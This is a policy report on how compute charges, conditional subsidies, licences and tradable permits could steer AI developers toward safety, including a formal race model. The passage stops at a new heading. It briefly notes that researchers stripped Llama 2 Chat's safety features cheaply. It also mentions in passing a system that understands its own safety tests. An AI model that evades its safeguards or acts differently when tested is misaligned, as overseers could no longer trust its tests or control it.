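# Compute-linked funding and licensing fees as indirect incentives for AI developers

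## What is an indirect incentive for AI developers?

An indirect incentive is a measure that changes the costs, funding or permissions an artificial intelligence (AI) developer faces but leaves the choice of action to the developer. A direct rule, by contrast, legally requires the developer to take or avoid a specific action. For example, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still decide for themselves much of how they test their large AI models before release. A government that wants more testing can order it, or it can leave the decision to the companies and change what that decision costs. Many of the indirect measures under discussion are tied to compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP), hours of chip use or money. No country has yet applied most of these measures to AI developers, so the case for them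 rests largely on theory and on experience in other industries.

Suppose a government wants developers to test new models more thoroughly, before release, for dangerous abilities such as writing software for cyberattacks. Under a direct rule, parliament prescribes the tests, and a developer that skips them breaks the law. The European Union's AI Act already contains roughly this kind of duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists among the Act's requirements that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" evaluate those models.

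A compute charge, a payment to a public body that rises with the compute a developer uses or buys, encourages testing only indirectly, by making big training runs more expensive. The developer may respond by running fewer of them and spending longer on each, by paying the charge and changing nothing, or by cutting its test team to cover the charge. A conditional subsidy (money, tax relief or compute only for developers who meet a stated safety condition) can be tied more closely to testing. For example, the state could pay half the bill of an outside laboratory that examines the model. The government could also set a safety compute share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to safety research, and let the company decide whether to use it for release tests or other safety work. A licence is a permission that a developer needs to train or release certain models, and the regulator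 can withdraw it. A company that expects to lose its licence after a bad release has a reason to test even if no rule specifies the tests.

### External costs

The economic argument for such measures begins with harm that falls on people other than the developer. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call this an external cost, and the developer's calculations leave it out. The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state can correct this omission by taxing harmful activities and subsidizing beneficial ones. In the textbook version, the tax on each unit of an activity equals the harm that unit does to others. The producer then bears the full cost of its choice and can look for the cheapest way to reduce the harm, which it usually knows better than the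 tax office does.

Suppose one more month of testing would cost a developer $10 million. It would reduce the developer's own expected losses, from lawsuits and departing customers, by $4 million and everyone else's expected losses by $20 million. Without intervention, the developer releases immediately, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. The month of testing is still worthwhile for society, since it saves $24 million in total. If the state charges the developer for the expected harm to others, the extra month also cuts that charge by $20 million. The developer then saves $24 million by spending $10 million, so it runs the tests.

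The incentive depends on the charge base, the quantity from which the authority calculates the charge. In the example the base was expected harm, which nobody can measure directly. If the state charges for compute instead, the month of testing does not reduce the charge, and may even raise it because tests use some compute. The developer would again have to spend 10 to save 4. A compute charge can still reduce harm if it leads the developer to train a smaller model, and researchers use formal models of competition between developers to try to establish when a price on compute helps.

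The same reasoning supports subsidies. A developer that finds a better way to test models benefits every rival who copies it, but cannot charge them for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that markets undersupply public goods, and that a government can make up part of the shortfall by subsidising the compute used to produce them.

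### Fees, taxes, fines and licences

Several kinds of payment and permission can create an incentive, and the law treats them differently. A tax is a compulsory payment to the state that isn't made in exchange for a specific service, and the revenue can be spent on anything. A fee pays for something specific, such as a regulator's examination of an application. It is a cost-recovery fee if the authority sets it to pay for its own work rather than to change the payer's conduct. A fine is a penalty for breaking a direct rule. A developer that pays a compute tax may lawfully carry on, while one that is fined has broken the law and may have to stop.

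Subsidies go from the state to the developer. Permits and licences are both permissions, and lawmakers use the two words loosely. A permit often covers one act or a measured amount of an activity, such as a tonne of emissions. In some pollution schemes, companies may trade permits, which gives the permits a price. A licence more often covers a continuing activity and comes with conditions.

Real schemes combine direct rules with indirect incentives. A regulator might, for example, license the release of large models on condition that the developer completes forty named tests, reports accidents within three days and pays $2 million a year. The testing and reporting requirements are direct rules. The annual fee and the threat of losing the licence are indirect incentives, though the fee may have little effect on a very large company. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above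 which legal duties or charges begin, also combines the two. The duties are direct rules, while the level of the threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it.

Sastry and colleagues sketch another mixture, in which cloud companies would give a developer access to very large amounts of compute only after it had submitted audit results. A developer could decline the audit, but it would not get the compute. Sastry and colleagues would not leave the decision to the cloud companies, which earn more when they grant access.

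Environmental law has long contained such mixtures. Ross and de Almeida (2024), in *Refining Reflexive Environmental Law by Nature and Nurture*, sort the instruments in legislation into six types. The traditional commands are technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment, and performance-based rules, which prescribe a result. Market-based rules give companies a financial reason to cut pollution. The other three types require disclosure, a self-assessment procedure, or a self-regulation scheme set up by the industry. A single statute often contains several types, which makes it hard to attribute the outcome to any one of them.

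### Compute-linked funding

Compute-linked funding is money or computing time for safety, with the amount set by a formula based on compute. Developers may pay it as a levy, receive it as support, or have to set it aside within their own operations. Each arrangement changes a company's financial calculations differently. For example, a developer might use 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each (these figures are again invented).

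A developer that uses 100 million chip-hours at $2 each would pay $5 million into a public fund for safety research under a levy of 5 cents per chip-hour, which raises the cost of its compute by 2.5 per cent. Under a matching scheme, the state gives the developer one free chip-hour for every chip-hour it spends on safety, which halves the price of safety work and leaves other prices unchanged. Under a required share of 10 per cent, no money leaves the company, but it must use 10 million chip-hours, worth $20 million, for safety research. Every nine chip-hours of product development then require one of safety research. This makes product development about 11 per cent more expensive if the company would otherwise have spent nothing on safety, but has no effect if it already spent a tenth of its compute on it.

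A requirement to devote a share of resources to safety research is hard to classify as direct or indirect, because developers must meet the amount set by law but can still choose which research to do. They have considerable freedom if they can also define what counts as safety research.

Governments already provide compute, mostly for reasons other than safety. Sastry and colleagues describe public programmes that widen access for users who cannot afford market rates, without rewarding safe conduct. They would like some of this support to go to particular defensive technologies, such as AI for protecting computer networks. They also warn that free compute can support unjustifiably risky research if nobody oversees the recipients, and that it is of little use to a group without skilled staff. Many economists would instead give cash and let recipients buy what they lack. For a safety programme,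 compute has one practical advantage over cash, because a provider can meter it and see whether the recipient used it.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than these other inputs because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big buildings with heavy power supplies. One example cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so much of the usage data a tax authority would need already exists. Finally, few firms supply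 it. In early 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market in designing graphics chips for data centres. An authority could therefore collect a charge from a few suppliers instead of billing developers directly.

More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both links are too loose to make compute a reliable measure of danger. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, so a fixed charge per operation buys more capability each year. The link between compute and danger is weaker still for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of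 the compute used for models like GPT-4. A model trained on biological data with similar compute could be far more dangerous than its fee would suggest. Changes after training can make a model more dangerous for even less money. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

The compute a company uses to run a finished model is an even worse guide to risk, because some users and some answers are much riskier than others. For these reasons, they think compute-based measures work best where the danger comes from a few general models with enormous training runs. That is only part of the problem, and a charge on compute would do almost nothing about the rest.

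### Reflexive law

Legal theory has its own argument for indirect control, which predates the debate about AI. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner distinguished three styles of law. Formal law sets general conditions and leaves the outcome open. Substantive law prescribes outcomes. Reflexive law shapes the organisation and procedures through which people reach their own decisions. He illustrated the difference with contracts. A court applying formal law checks only whether the parties validly agreed, while substantive law sets or alters the terms. Reflexive law evens out bargaining power and makes the parties take some account of outsiders, then lets them agree on whatever terms they like. Wage bargaining between unions and employers comes fairly close to this in practice, because the law determines who may bargain and by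 what procedure, and influences the wage only indirectly.

Teubner drew much of his reasoning from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of specialised systems (the economy, science, politics, law), each of which works by its own criteria. To run such a system from outside, lawmakers would need a model nearly as complex as the system itself, which they do not have. Detailed commands therefore either fail, or succeed but damage what they regulate. Teubner proposed that instead of controlling companies and other organisations from outside, law should build up internal structures that make them sensitive to the harm they do to the outside world. For an AI developer, a statute based on this idea might not list required tests but require a safety committee that chooses the tests, sees all the results and can delay a release.

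A duty to have such a committee is itself a direct rule about the company's structure, whereas a compute charge changes a price but not the structure. Reflexive law and indirect incentives therefore overlap but are not the same. Both rest on the judgement that somebody inside the company should choose the safety measure.

Teubner called his own result "merely hypothetical" and said it would have to withstand strong empirical testing. He also said that this kind of decentralised control must fail when one side has more power and information than the other and resists attempts to correct the imbalance. His example was consumer protection. AI development looks like another, because developers know their models far better than any official does.

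Luhmann doubted political steering, which Mayntz, in *Steering*, defines as a deliberate political attempt to guide or direct parts of society, including the economy. People usually picture steering as one party acting on an object, as when the state steers the economy. Huang (2019), in *Notes on Niklas Luhmann's Opinion of Political Steering*, describes Luhmann's alternative. Steering means reducing a difference, much as a thermostat closes the gap between the set temperature and the room temperature, and a system can reduce only a difference that it has set for itself. On this view, a finance ministry that imposes a compute charge can close the gap between its planned and actual revenue. The developer closes a different gap, between its costs and its budget, and may do so with smaller models, higher prices or fewer safety staff. Luhmann also feared that politicians who use law for social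 engineering would overstrain it, because the law's own task is to keep expectations stable.

The thesis is more useful as a warning about the Pigouvian calculation than as a literal claim. Taken literally, it rules out any dependable response to a tax, and few students of public policy would go that far, because steering can be difficult and still succeed under some conditions. The Pigouvian calculation assumes that a company will respond to a higher cost by finding the cheapest way to reduce harm, but the company makes that decision internally, where the ministry cannot see it.

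Ross and de Almeida criticise reflexive law from the opposite side. They accept its goal, that companies should examine their own performance critically and reorganise in response, but deny that traditional commands prevent this. A strict performance standard may also prompt a company to examine itself. In their reading, self-regulation, disclosure and procedural duties have proved just as open to capture by the industry and just as likely to become routine. Their framework identifies which legal techniques could prompt self-examination, but they leave the question of whether companies respond to later empirical work.

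### When to leave the choice to developers

If nobody can yet specify what safe practice is, a government has good reason to use indirect instruments, which reward results or put a price on risk and let developers find the method. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of the most advanced models are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still immature, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to improve on current practice. Under these conditions, a rule that names a particular test can soon be out of date, and a company that needs only to pass the test will learn to do so without necessarily making its models safer.

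They recommend binding high-level principles, close oversight of how developers meet them, and quickly building up the regulator's skills, with more specific rules later. They do not conclude that governments should rely on prices. They also assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practice than at drafting detailed rules for it. The developer's superior knowledge is therefore a reason to let it propose the test, but a poor reason to let it decide whether the test was good enough.

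Indirect instruments also work poorly when the state lacks information. The state needs an estimate of the harm to set a Pigouvian charge, and it must be able to recognise safe conduct to run a conditional subsidy. If it cannot, developers may collect the subsidy through symbolic compliance, adopting the visible structures without materially changing practice or risk. Sastry and colleagues raise the same difficulty about steering compute towards good projects and away from bad ones. They call this a blunt tool because officials need reliable information in advance about who will do harm.

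Some harm is also so great that no company could compensate the victims. Sastry and colleagues think controls in advance are justified for such harm, although they observe that policymakers often prefer to impose a cost, such as a tax or a fine, after the damage has occurred. A company can lose only what it owns, so a $5 trillion bill deters a firm worth $50 billion no more than a $50 billion bill would.

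A compute charge avoids that trap because the developer pays at the time of training, regardless of what happens afterwards. Its weakness is that the government sets the price per unit of compute without knowing how much the developer will use. A rich company, or one that believes it is in a race, can pay and go ahead. With a prohibition, the government fixes what may not happen and accepts uncertainty about the cost to the economy, though officials still have to work out which models to prohibit. If every tonne of a pollutant does a little more damage, a mistake in the price is tolerable and next year's rate can correct it. A single release that helps somebody start an epidemic leaves no time for correction, so a government that takes this danger seriously has little reason to let developers pay for permission.

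## When does a charge on compute make AI development safer?

Developers use compute to make their models both safer and more capable, so whether a charge on compute makes development safer depends on what they cut when they buy less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this with a formal model of a race between developers. In the model, a higher price for compute reduces the risk of a disaster only if the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as models improve. Otherwise, the charge makes a disaster more likely.

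### The race model

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount X<sub>p</sub> for performance and an amount X<sub>s</sub> for safety. Two formulas turn these amounts into performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B · X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · p<sup>−θ</sup>

B measures how productive the developer is, so doubling B doubles the performance from the same compute. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly performance grows with compute. At β = 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. A and α (alpha) do the same for safety. Jensen and colleagues chose formulas of this shape because many experiments have found that neural networks' performance grows with compute this way. They had far less evidence for safety, mainly results on a few benchmarks.

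The last symbol, θ (theta), links the two formulas. When performance rises by 1 per cent and safety compute stays the same, s falls by about θ per cent. A high θ means each gain in capability makes the system much harder to keep safe. θ can be near zero or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

The developers compete for a single prize worth 1. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 beats a rival with a performance of 1 three times out of four. A developer's safety, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster. At s = 4 the odds are four to one, which is a probability of s/(1 + s) = 0.8. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance that none happens is the product of these probabilities. In a second version, only the winner can cause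 one.

A disaster cancels the prize and costs each developer an amount d. In the main version, a developer therefore expects to earn:

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r · (X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

All developers choose simultaneously, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that cut its performance compute alone would lose ground to its rival. But if a uniform charge leads two identical developers to cut theirs in the same proportion, both slow down and each still wins half the time.

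### Why a higher price can help or harm

The main result on uniform prices, Claim 1, concerns identical developers. The chance of avoiding a disaster rises with the price r if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason becomes visible when the first formula replaces p in the second:

s = (A / B<sup>θ</sup>) · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · X<sub>p</sub><sup>−θβ</sup>

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor, c, the change in safety compute multiplies s by c<sup>α</sup> and the change in performance compute divides it by c<sup>θβ</sup>, so s changes by a factor of c<sup>α−θβ</sup>. When α is greater than θβ, a larger operation is safer, and a charge that shrinks it increases the danger. The charge improves safety only when θβ is greater than α, or equivalently when θ > α/β.

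Jensen and colleagues reverse the condition in their introduction. They write that safety rises with the price if safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending, which would mean that α exceeds θβ. Their derivation, abstract and plotted example all support θ > α/β, so the introduction looks like a mistake.

The condition is easier to understand in terms of safety's share of total compute. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the performance compute. To keep the odds of disaster unchanged, the developer needs twice the safety compute if θ is 0.5, but eight times as much if θ is 1.5. Safety's share of the total therefore shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. Jensen's summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, likewise concludes that more expensive compute is likely to improve safety if safety work will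 need an increasing portion of compute as capabilities grow.

Suppose two identical developers have α = β = 0.5 and s = 4. Each avoids a disaster with probability 0.8, so the chance that neither causes one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A charge then leads each developer to halve both its safety compute and its performance compute. At θ = 0.5, s falls to about 3.36 and the chance of no disaster to about 0.59. At θ = 1.5, s rises to about 4.76 and the chance to about 0.68. At θ = 1, the effects of the two cuts cancel and the chance stays at 0.64.

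Halving both amounts is a simplification because it keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. In the full model, developers also change this split when they buy less compute. When a disaster becomes more likely, extra safety compute is worth more to them, so they shift some compute towards safety, and they do the opposite when a disaster becomes less likely. In this example, these shifts make both changes in risk smaller but don't reverse them.

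The scaling step is exact algebra, but Jensen and colleagues checked the claim about equilibrium numerically rather than proving it. In their program, each developer repeatedly responds to the other's last choice until neither changes, and the claim held at many combinations of values. They describe such results as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. Their developers also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model does not cover a charge that drives the smaller company out. The prize is fixed too, whereas in reality a better AI system usually earns more.

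The model also holds B, the performance gained per unit of compute, fixed, and this assumption may matter more. Expensive compute gives developers a reason to get more performance out of each unit. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls had this effect on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could not buy the best chips and matched leading models at a fraction of their training cost. Because B<sup>θ</sup> is in the denominator of the safety formula, better performance methods lower safety unless safety methods also improve. In the example with θ = 1.5, a 12 per cent gain in performance per unit of compute would cancel the improvement from 0.64 to 0.68.

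### What is known about θ

To rely on Claim 1, a government would need to know whether θ is above or below α/β, and Jensen and colleagues offer no estimate. They cite research from 2022 in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. If safety in general kept pace like that, cheaper compute could be the safer policy. But getting a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is a narrow problem, and θ could be low for it yet high for controlling a system that understands its own safety tests. A regulator with access to developers' records could at least check whether the share of compute needed to hold a given risk steady has grown from one generation of models to the next.

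The answer would matter less if the charge applied only to performance compute, whereas the race model puts the same price on performance and safety compute. Developers would then have no reason to economise on safety, and the same formulas imply that a higher price would help whenever θ is above zero. In the example, halving performance compute alone raises the chance of no disaster from 0.64 to about 0.68 at θ = 0.5, and to about 0.76 at θ = 1.5. But somebody would have to distinguish safety compute from other compute, and developers would have a strong incentive to label as much as possible as safety.

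Jensen is himself cautious about uniform prices. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, he writes that price changes alone do not seem especially promising, and that taxes or subsidies which depend on conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better. (In the same model a subsidy to a single developer can help or harm, depending on its size.)

### Operations, chips and tokens

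A real charge has to apply to something specific, and that choice affects who pays. A tax on training operations, often called a FLOP tax, comes closest to the race model. A tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, applies when someone buys the hardware. A token tax applies when a company sells a finished model's output, usually billed in tokens, which are short fragments of text. Tradable permits cap the total compute for certain training runs and let developers buy and sell shares of that total.

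| Charge on | Who pays | What it discourages | Does safety work cost more too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | The developer | Large training runs | Yes, where it involves training |
| Chips | The buyer, through the supplier | Adding computing capacity | Yes, all of it |
| Tokens sold | The AI company, which may raise its prices | Use of finished models | Not inside the company; outside testers who buy access may pay |
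| Permits for large training runs | The developer | Large runs, especially with weak safeguards if permits are risk-weighted | Yes, within a covered run |

A FLOP tax falls on the activity that most worries people who fear very capable models. It would need an agreed way to count operations across different chips, and developers would owe less as algorithms improved. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company whose tax halves when its finished model needs half as many operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens.

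A chip tax is simpler to collect because few companies supply advanced chips. But a company that already owns 100,000 chips pays nothing extra for its next training run, while a newcomer has to pay before it can start. The tax would therefore protect the developers with the largest stocks for the first few years. It would also cover every use of the chips, including university research and safety tests.

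Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine two tax bases that lie between these. One is the purchase of data-centre compute, which covers both training and running finished models. Large companies could avoid this tax by building their own data centres, unless it also covered internal use. The state would then have to charge per unit, because internal use has no sale price to tax. The other base is the electricity and water that data centres consume. Utilities already meter both, and the tax would apply regardless of who owns the data centre. But officials would struggle to separate AI from everything else that data centres do, and a kilowatt-hour used for a safety test would be taxed like any other. This type of charge is the closest to practice, as Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres'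 electricity use.

Irwin and colleagues propose token taxes for a different purpose, to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced taxpaying workers. The tax would be a percentage of the price of tokens. It would apply only to final consumers, so a company that buys a chatbot for its own business would pay nothing, and small AI companies would be exempt. As a safety measure, the tax would miss training, which involves no sale of tokens. A developer could build a dangerous system, keep it in-house and never owe anything. The tax would still reduce what a developer earns from winning the race, to the extent that the developer could not pass it on to customers. In the race model, a smaller prize discourages spending much as more expensive compute does.

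A token tax is also harder to collect than billing records make it seem. Only the AI company sees the whole process that produces an answer, so it can under-report tokens or substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the token count from outside, that tax offices apply a standard rate if this fails, and that auditors look inside the model as a last resort. They concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so any token tax introduced now would depend on the auditors. Companies that run open models on their own machines would escape the audits.

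### Tradable permits

A permit scheme fixes the quantity of compute and lets the market set the price. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum, proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs, cap the total compute for them in a given period, and issue permits that developers can trade. A developer desperate to win could outbid the others but could not increase the total, so the cap would hold even if rich companies barely responded to price.

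Christoph would also weight the permits by risk. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, and one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. As a made-up example, suppose the permits for a run cost $100 million at the standard weight. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $80 million, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $150 million. Better safeguards would save a developer $70 million on that run, whereas they would save it nothing under a uniform charge.

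This scheme is close to the conditional tax that Jensen prefers, but the evaluators would have a hard job. The developer needs the permits before it trains the new model, so the evaluators can judge only the developer's earlier models, plans and security. Christoph acknowledges other problems, including how to define a high-stakes run and how to stop developers from splitting one run into several smaller ones. He also accepts that carbon markets, on which he based the scheme, took years to calibrate.

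Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap on running finished models for customers but not on training, because they fear that capping training would damage research. Companies would receive allowances free, and efficient ones could sell any they did not need. Free allowances can still discourage use, since a company cannot sell the ones it uses. In their formal model, a company whose own cost per operation is a uses (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> operations, where k describes how quickly extra operations improve the results. When an allowance for one operation sells at a price b, the company uses (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> instead. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation, use falls by about 29 per cent.

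That calculation treats each company's allowance as fixed, but under the proposed rules a company that performs more operations receives more allowances. The scheme would therefore limit energy per operation more firmly than the number of operations. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their model does not include safety, so their result gives no reason to expect fewer dangerous training runs.

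### A levy for safety research

A charge on compute can also make AI development safer by raising money for safety research. The Stanford economist Charles Jones ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by asking whether governments should tax GPUs for this purpose. He leaves the question open, but the rest of his paper gives an idea of how much might be worth spending.

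Jones starts with the $10 million value that American agencies commonly place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. To find the best level of safety spending, he multiplies how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is 0.01 × 1 per cent × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

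Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts Jones's minimum of 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. A 1 per cent levy on compute could not raise nearly that much, because it would need $31 trillion of taxable spending, roughly the size of the whole American economy.

A levy could still raise a large sum compared with present public budgets. Bornstein and Bedi estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to answer its users' queries, at a purchase cost of $3.6 billion. A 1 per cent levy on that purchase would raise $36 million, paid once. According to Faivre and Cen, the 2026 budget gave at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American federal agency, of which no more than $10 million was for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The levy on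 one company's chips, for answering queries alone, would therefore raise more than three times the Center's allotment. Every further $100 billion of taxed purchases would add $1 billion.

Such a levy would do almost nothing through its effect on the price of compute. If both developers in the worked example cut all their compute by 1 per cent, the chance of no disaster at θ = 1.5 would rise from 64 to about 64.06 per cent. Research funded by the levy could achieve more. Results that every developer can use increase A, the amount of safety each gets from its compute, and this helps at any value of θ. At θ = 0.5, where the charge itself reduces safety, the research would need to raise A by only 0.25 per cent to make up for it. A small levy with well-spent revenue is therefore much less risky than a large charge whose benefit depends on θ.

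Spending the money well is the hard part. The law would have to reserve the revenue for safety research, and even then public funding for safety would not rise if the government cut its existing safety budget by the same amount. Developers might also do less of their own safety work once the public pays for some of it. Some of the research may make models more capable as well as safer. Jones assumes how effective the spending would be, so his figures can't be used to determine whether laboratories could put billions of dollars to good use.

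### Developers who disagree about the risk

Compute is a rough guide to danger, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxing the harm itself fails when developers and the regulator disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot see what developers believe. Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. A developer who puts the chance at 2 per cent expects to pay only $2 million under a tax equal to the damage, so the tax deters it too little. The regulator could correct this by charging $500 million for the same damage. But a developer who agrees with the regulator about the risk would then expect to pay $50 million, and might abandon a release that is worth making.

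Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system at once or must try it on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to allow a general release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind. They also note that the economist Joshua Gans found that a tax set in advance can achieve the best outcome in a model without hidden disagreement.

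The objection applies less directly to a compute charge, which does not depend on how small the developer thinks the danger is. But the developer's beliefs still affect how it uses the compute it buys. In the race model, a developer who overestimates A thinks safety needs little compute and gives it too little, and a uniform charge does not correct the mistake. A trial with users would reveal some of these mistakes, but only after training, which would be too late if the system causes harm inside the company or is stolen before its release.

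### Relocation

Training runs are easy to move because a model trained in one country can serve customers in another. Faivre and Cen warn that data-centre taxes give companies a reason to shift computation to states or countries with lower rates. If they did, the taxing country would lose investment, and any dangerous training run would still happen, perhaps under weaker supervision.

A charge may also change the race between developers if some avoid it by moving abroad, since they gain a cost advantage over those that stay. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* warns that a small advantage for one developer can be especially bad for safety, because those behind may cut corners to catch up. A charge that only some developers pay may therefore affect safety differently from one that slows all of them equally.

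Each way of stopping companies from moving abroad to avoid the charge has a drawback. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens in the customer's country, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre. This works because customers are less mobile than computers, but the tax would not cover training. Bornstein and Bedi would give companies free allowances so that they stay, but free allowances raise no money for research. A charge collected from chip suppliers could still apply to chips used abroad, but only if the suppliers' home governments agreed to levy it.

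The remaining option is for several countries to adopt the same charge. Faivre and Cen expect this to reduce relocation, but countries that host the leading developers have the most to lose and considerable power to resist. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues reply that a group of countries with a large market, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate than any one of them. Their argument is plausible for a tax on sales to European customers, but much less plausible for a charge on training runs in Texas.

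### Higher prices and slower use

A developer that has to pay a charge on compute may pass it on to its customers. Faivre and Cen point out that this can still serve the purpose of a tax, because higher prices reduce use. This argument works well where harm grows with use, as it does with electricity consumption, but poorly where the danger lies in the existence of a very capable model, since the developer trains the same model and its customers pay the charge. Higher prices may also deter the wrong customers. Irwin and colleagues worry about people who can only just afford AI services, while a well-funded criminal would hardly notice the increase.

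More expensive compute would also delay useful products, including medical research and tools that defend computer networks. The race model measures the chance of a disaster and leaves out these losses, so a charge that stopped all progress could look like a success whenever θ was high enough. A government would have to weigh the delay against the reduction in risk, which requires estimates of both.

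Irwin and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by exempting small companies and phasing the charge in only once AI profits are very large. The delay suits a tax that replaces lost revenue, because the need for it grows with those profits. A charge meant to discourage dangerous training runs has to start earlier, because a developer may train the dangerous model years before making a profit.

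## Do subsidies and rewards buy more safety than charges?

In formal models, a subsidy improves safety more than a general change in the price of compute does, if developers have to be safe to receive it. An unconditional subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

Suppose a government has $100 million for AI developers. It can subsidize one developer's compute for any purpose, which is unconditional support. It can pay only for safety research. It can pay developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough, and let them spend the money as they like. Or it can offer the money as a prize for solving a specific safety problem, and keep it if nobody succeeds.

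### Cheaper compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues also used their race model to study a discount for a single developer, lowering its price of compute while holding its rival's constant. Unless θ (the rate at which greater capability makes safety harder) was low, the chance of avoiding a disaster fell at first. It recovered only when the discount became very large, and approached certainty as the price approached zero.

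A small discount leads the developer to pursue more performance, and at a high θ its safety work does not keep up. The rival, now slightly behind, also has a reason to cut corners on safety. A very large discount ends the race, because more performance then barely improves the developer's chance of winning. Two equal developers each win half the time, and if one doubles its performance, its chance rises to two in three. A developer with 99 times its rival's performance wins 99 per cent of the time, and doubling its performance adds only half a percentage point. It gains more by using its cheap compute for safety. This holds only if the prize has a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues concede that a developer who wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake might keep pushing for performance even without a serious rival.

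Most governments could afford only a modest discount, so it matters who gets it. In one example, Jensen and colleagues assumed that one developer got twice its rival's performance from the same compute, then offered compute at half price to one or both. At a high θ, helping the stronger developer was better than helping the weaker one because it eased some of the competitive pressure on the stronger one, but helping neither was better still. A discount for the stronger developer gave the best result only in a middle range of θ. At a low θ, when either developer could cause a disaster, the weaker one was the better choice, since a wider gap would have pushed the weaker developer to cut corners.

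Helping the more careful developer instead, as many people would, can also backfire. A developer may be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. Jensen and colleagues compared a developer that correctly judged how hard safety was with a rival that thought it was easier. When only the winner of the race could cause a disaster, helping the careful developer was safer if the rival was badly mistaken, but helping the rival was sometimes safer if it was only somewhat mistaken.

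A developer may also be careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster. In that case, the discount often did more good when it went to the less careful rival. A careless developer that falls behind gives up far more safety to catch up than a careful one does, so a discount for the careful developer puts pressure on the company that responds worst to it. In an earlier exploration of the model, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen found cases in which the careful developer should pay more for compute than its rival even though it was also better at producing safety. He suspected that this depended on letting the loser of the race cause a disaster. By contrast, in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that cannot win gives up.

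### Concentrated power

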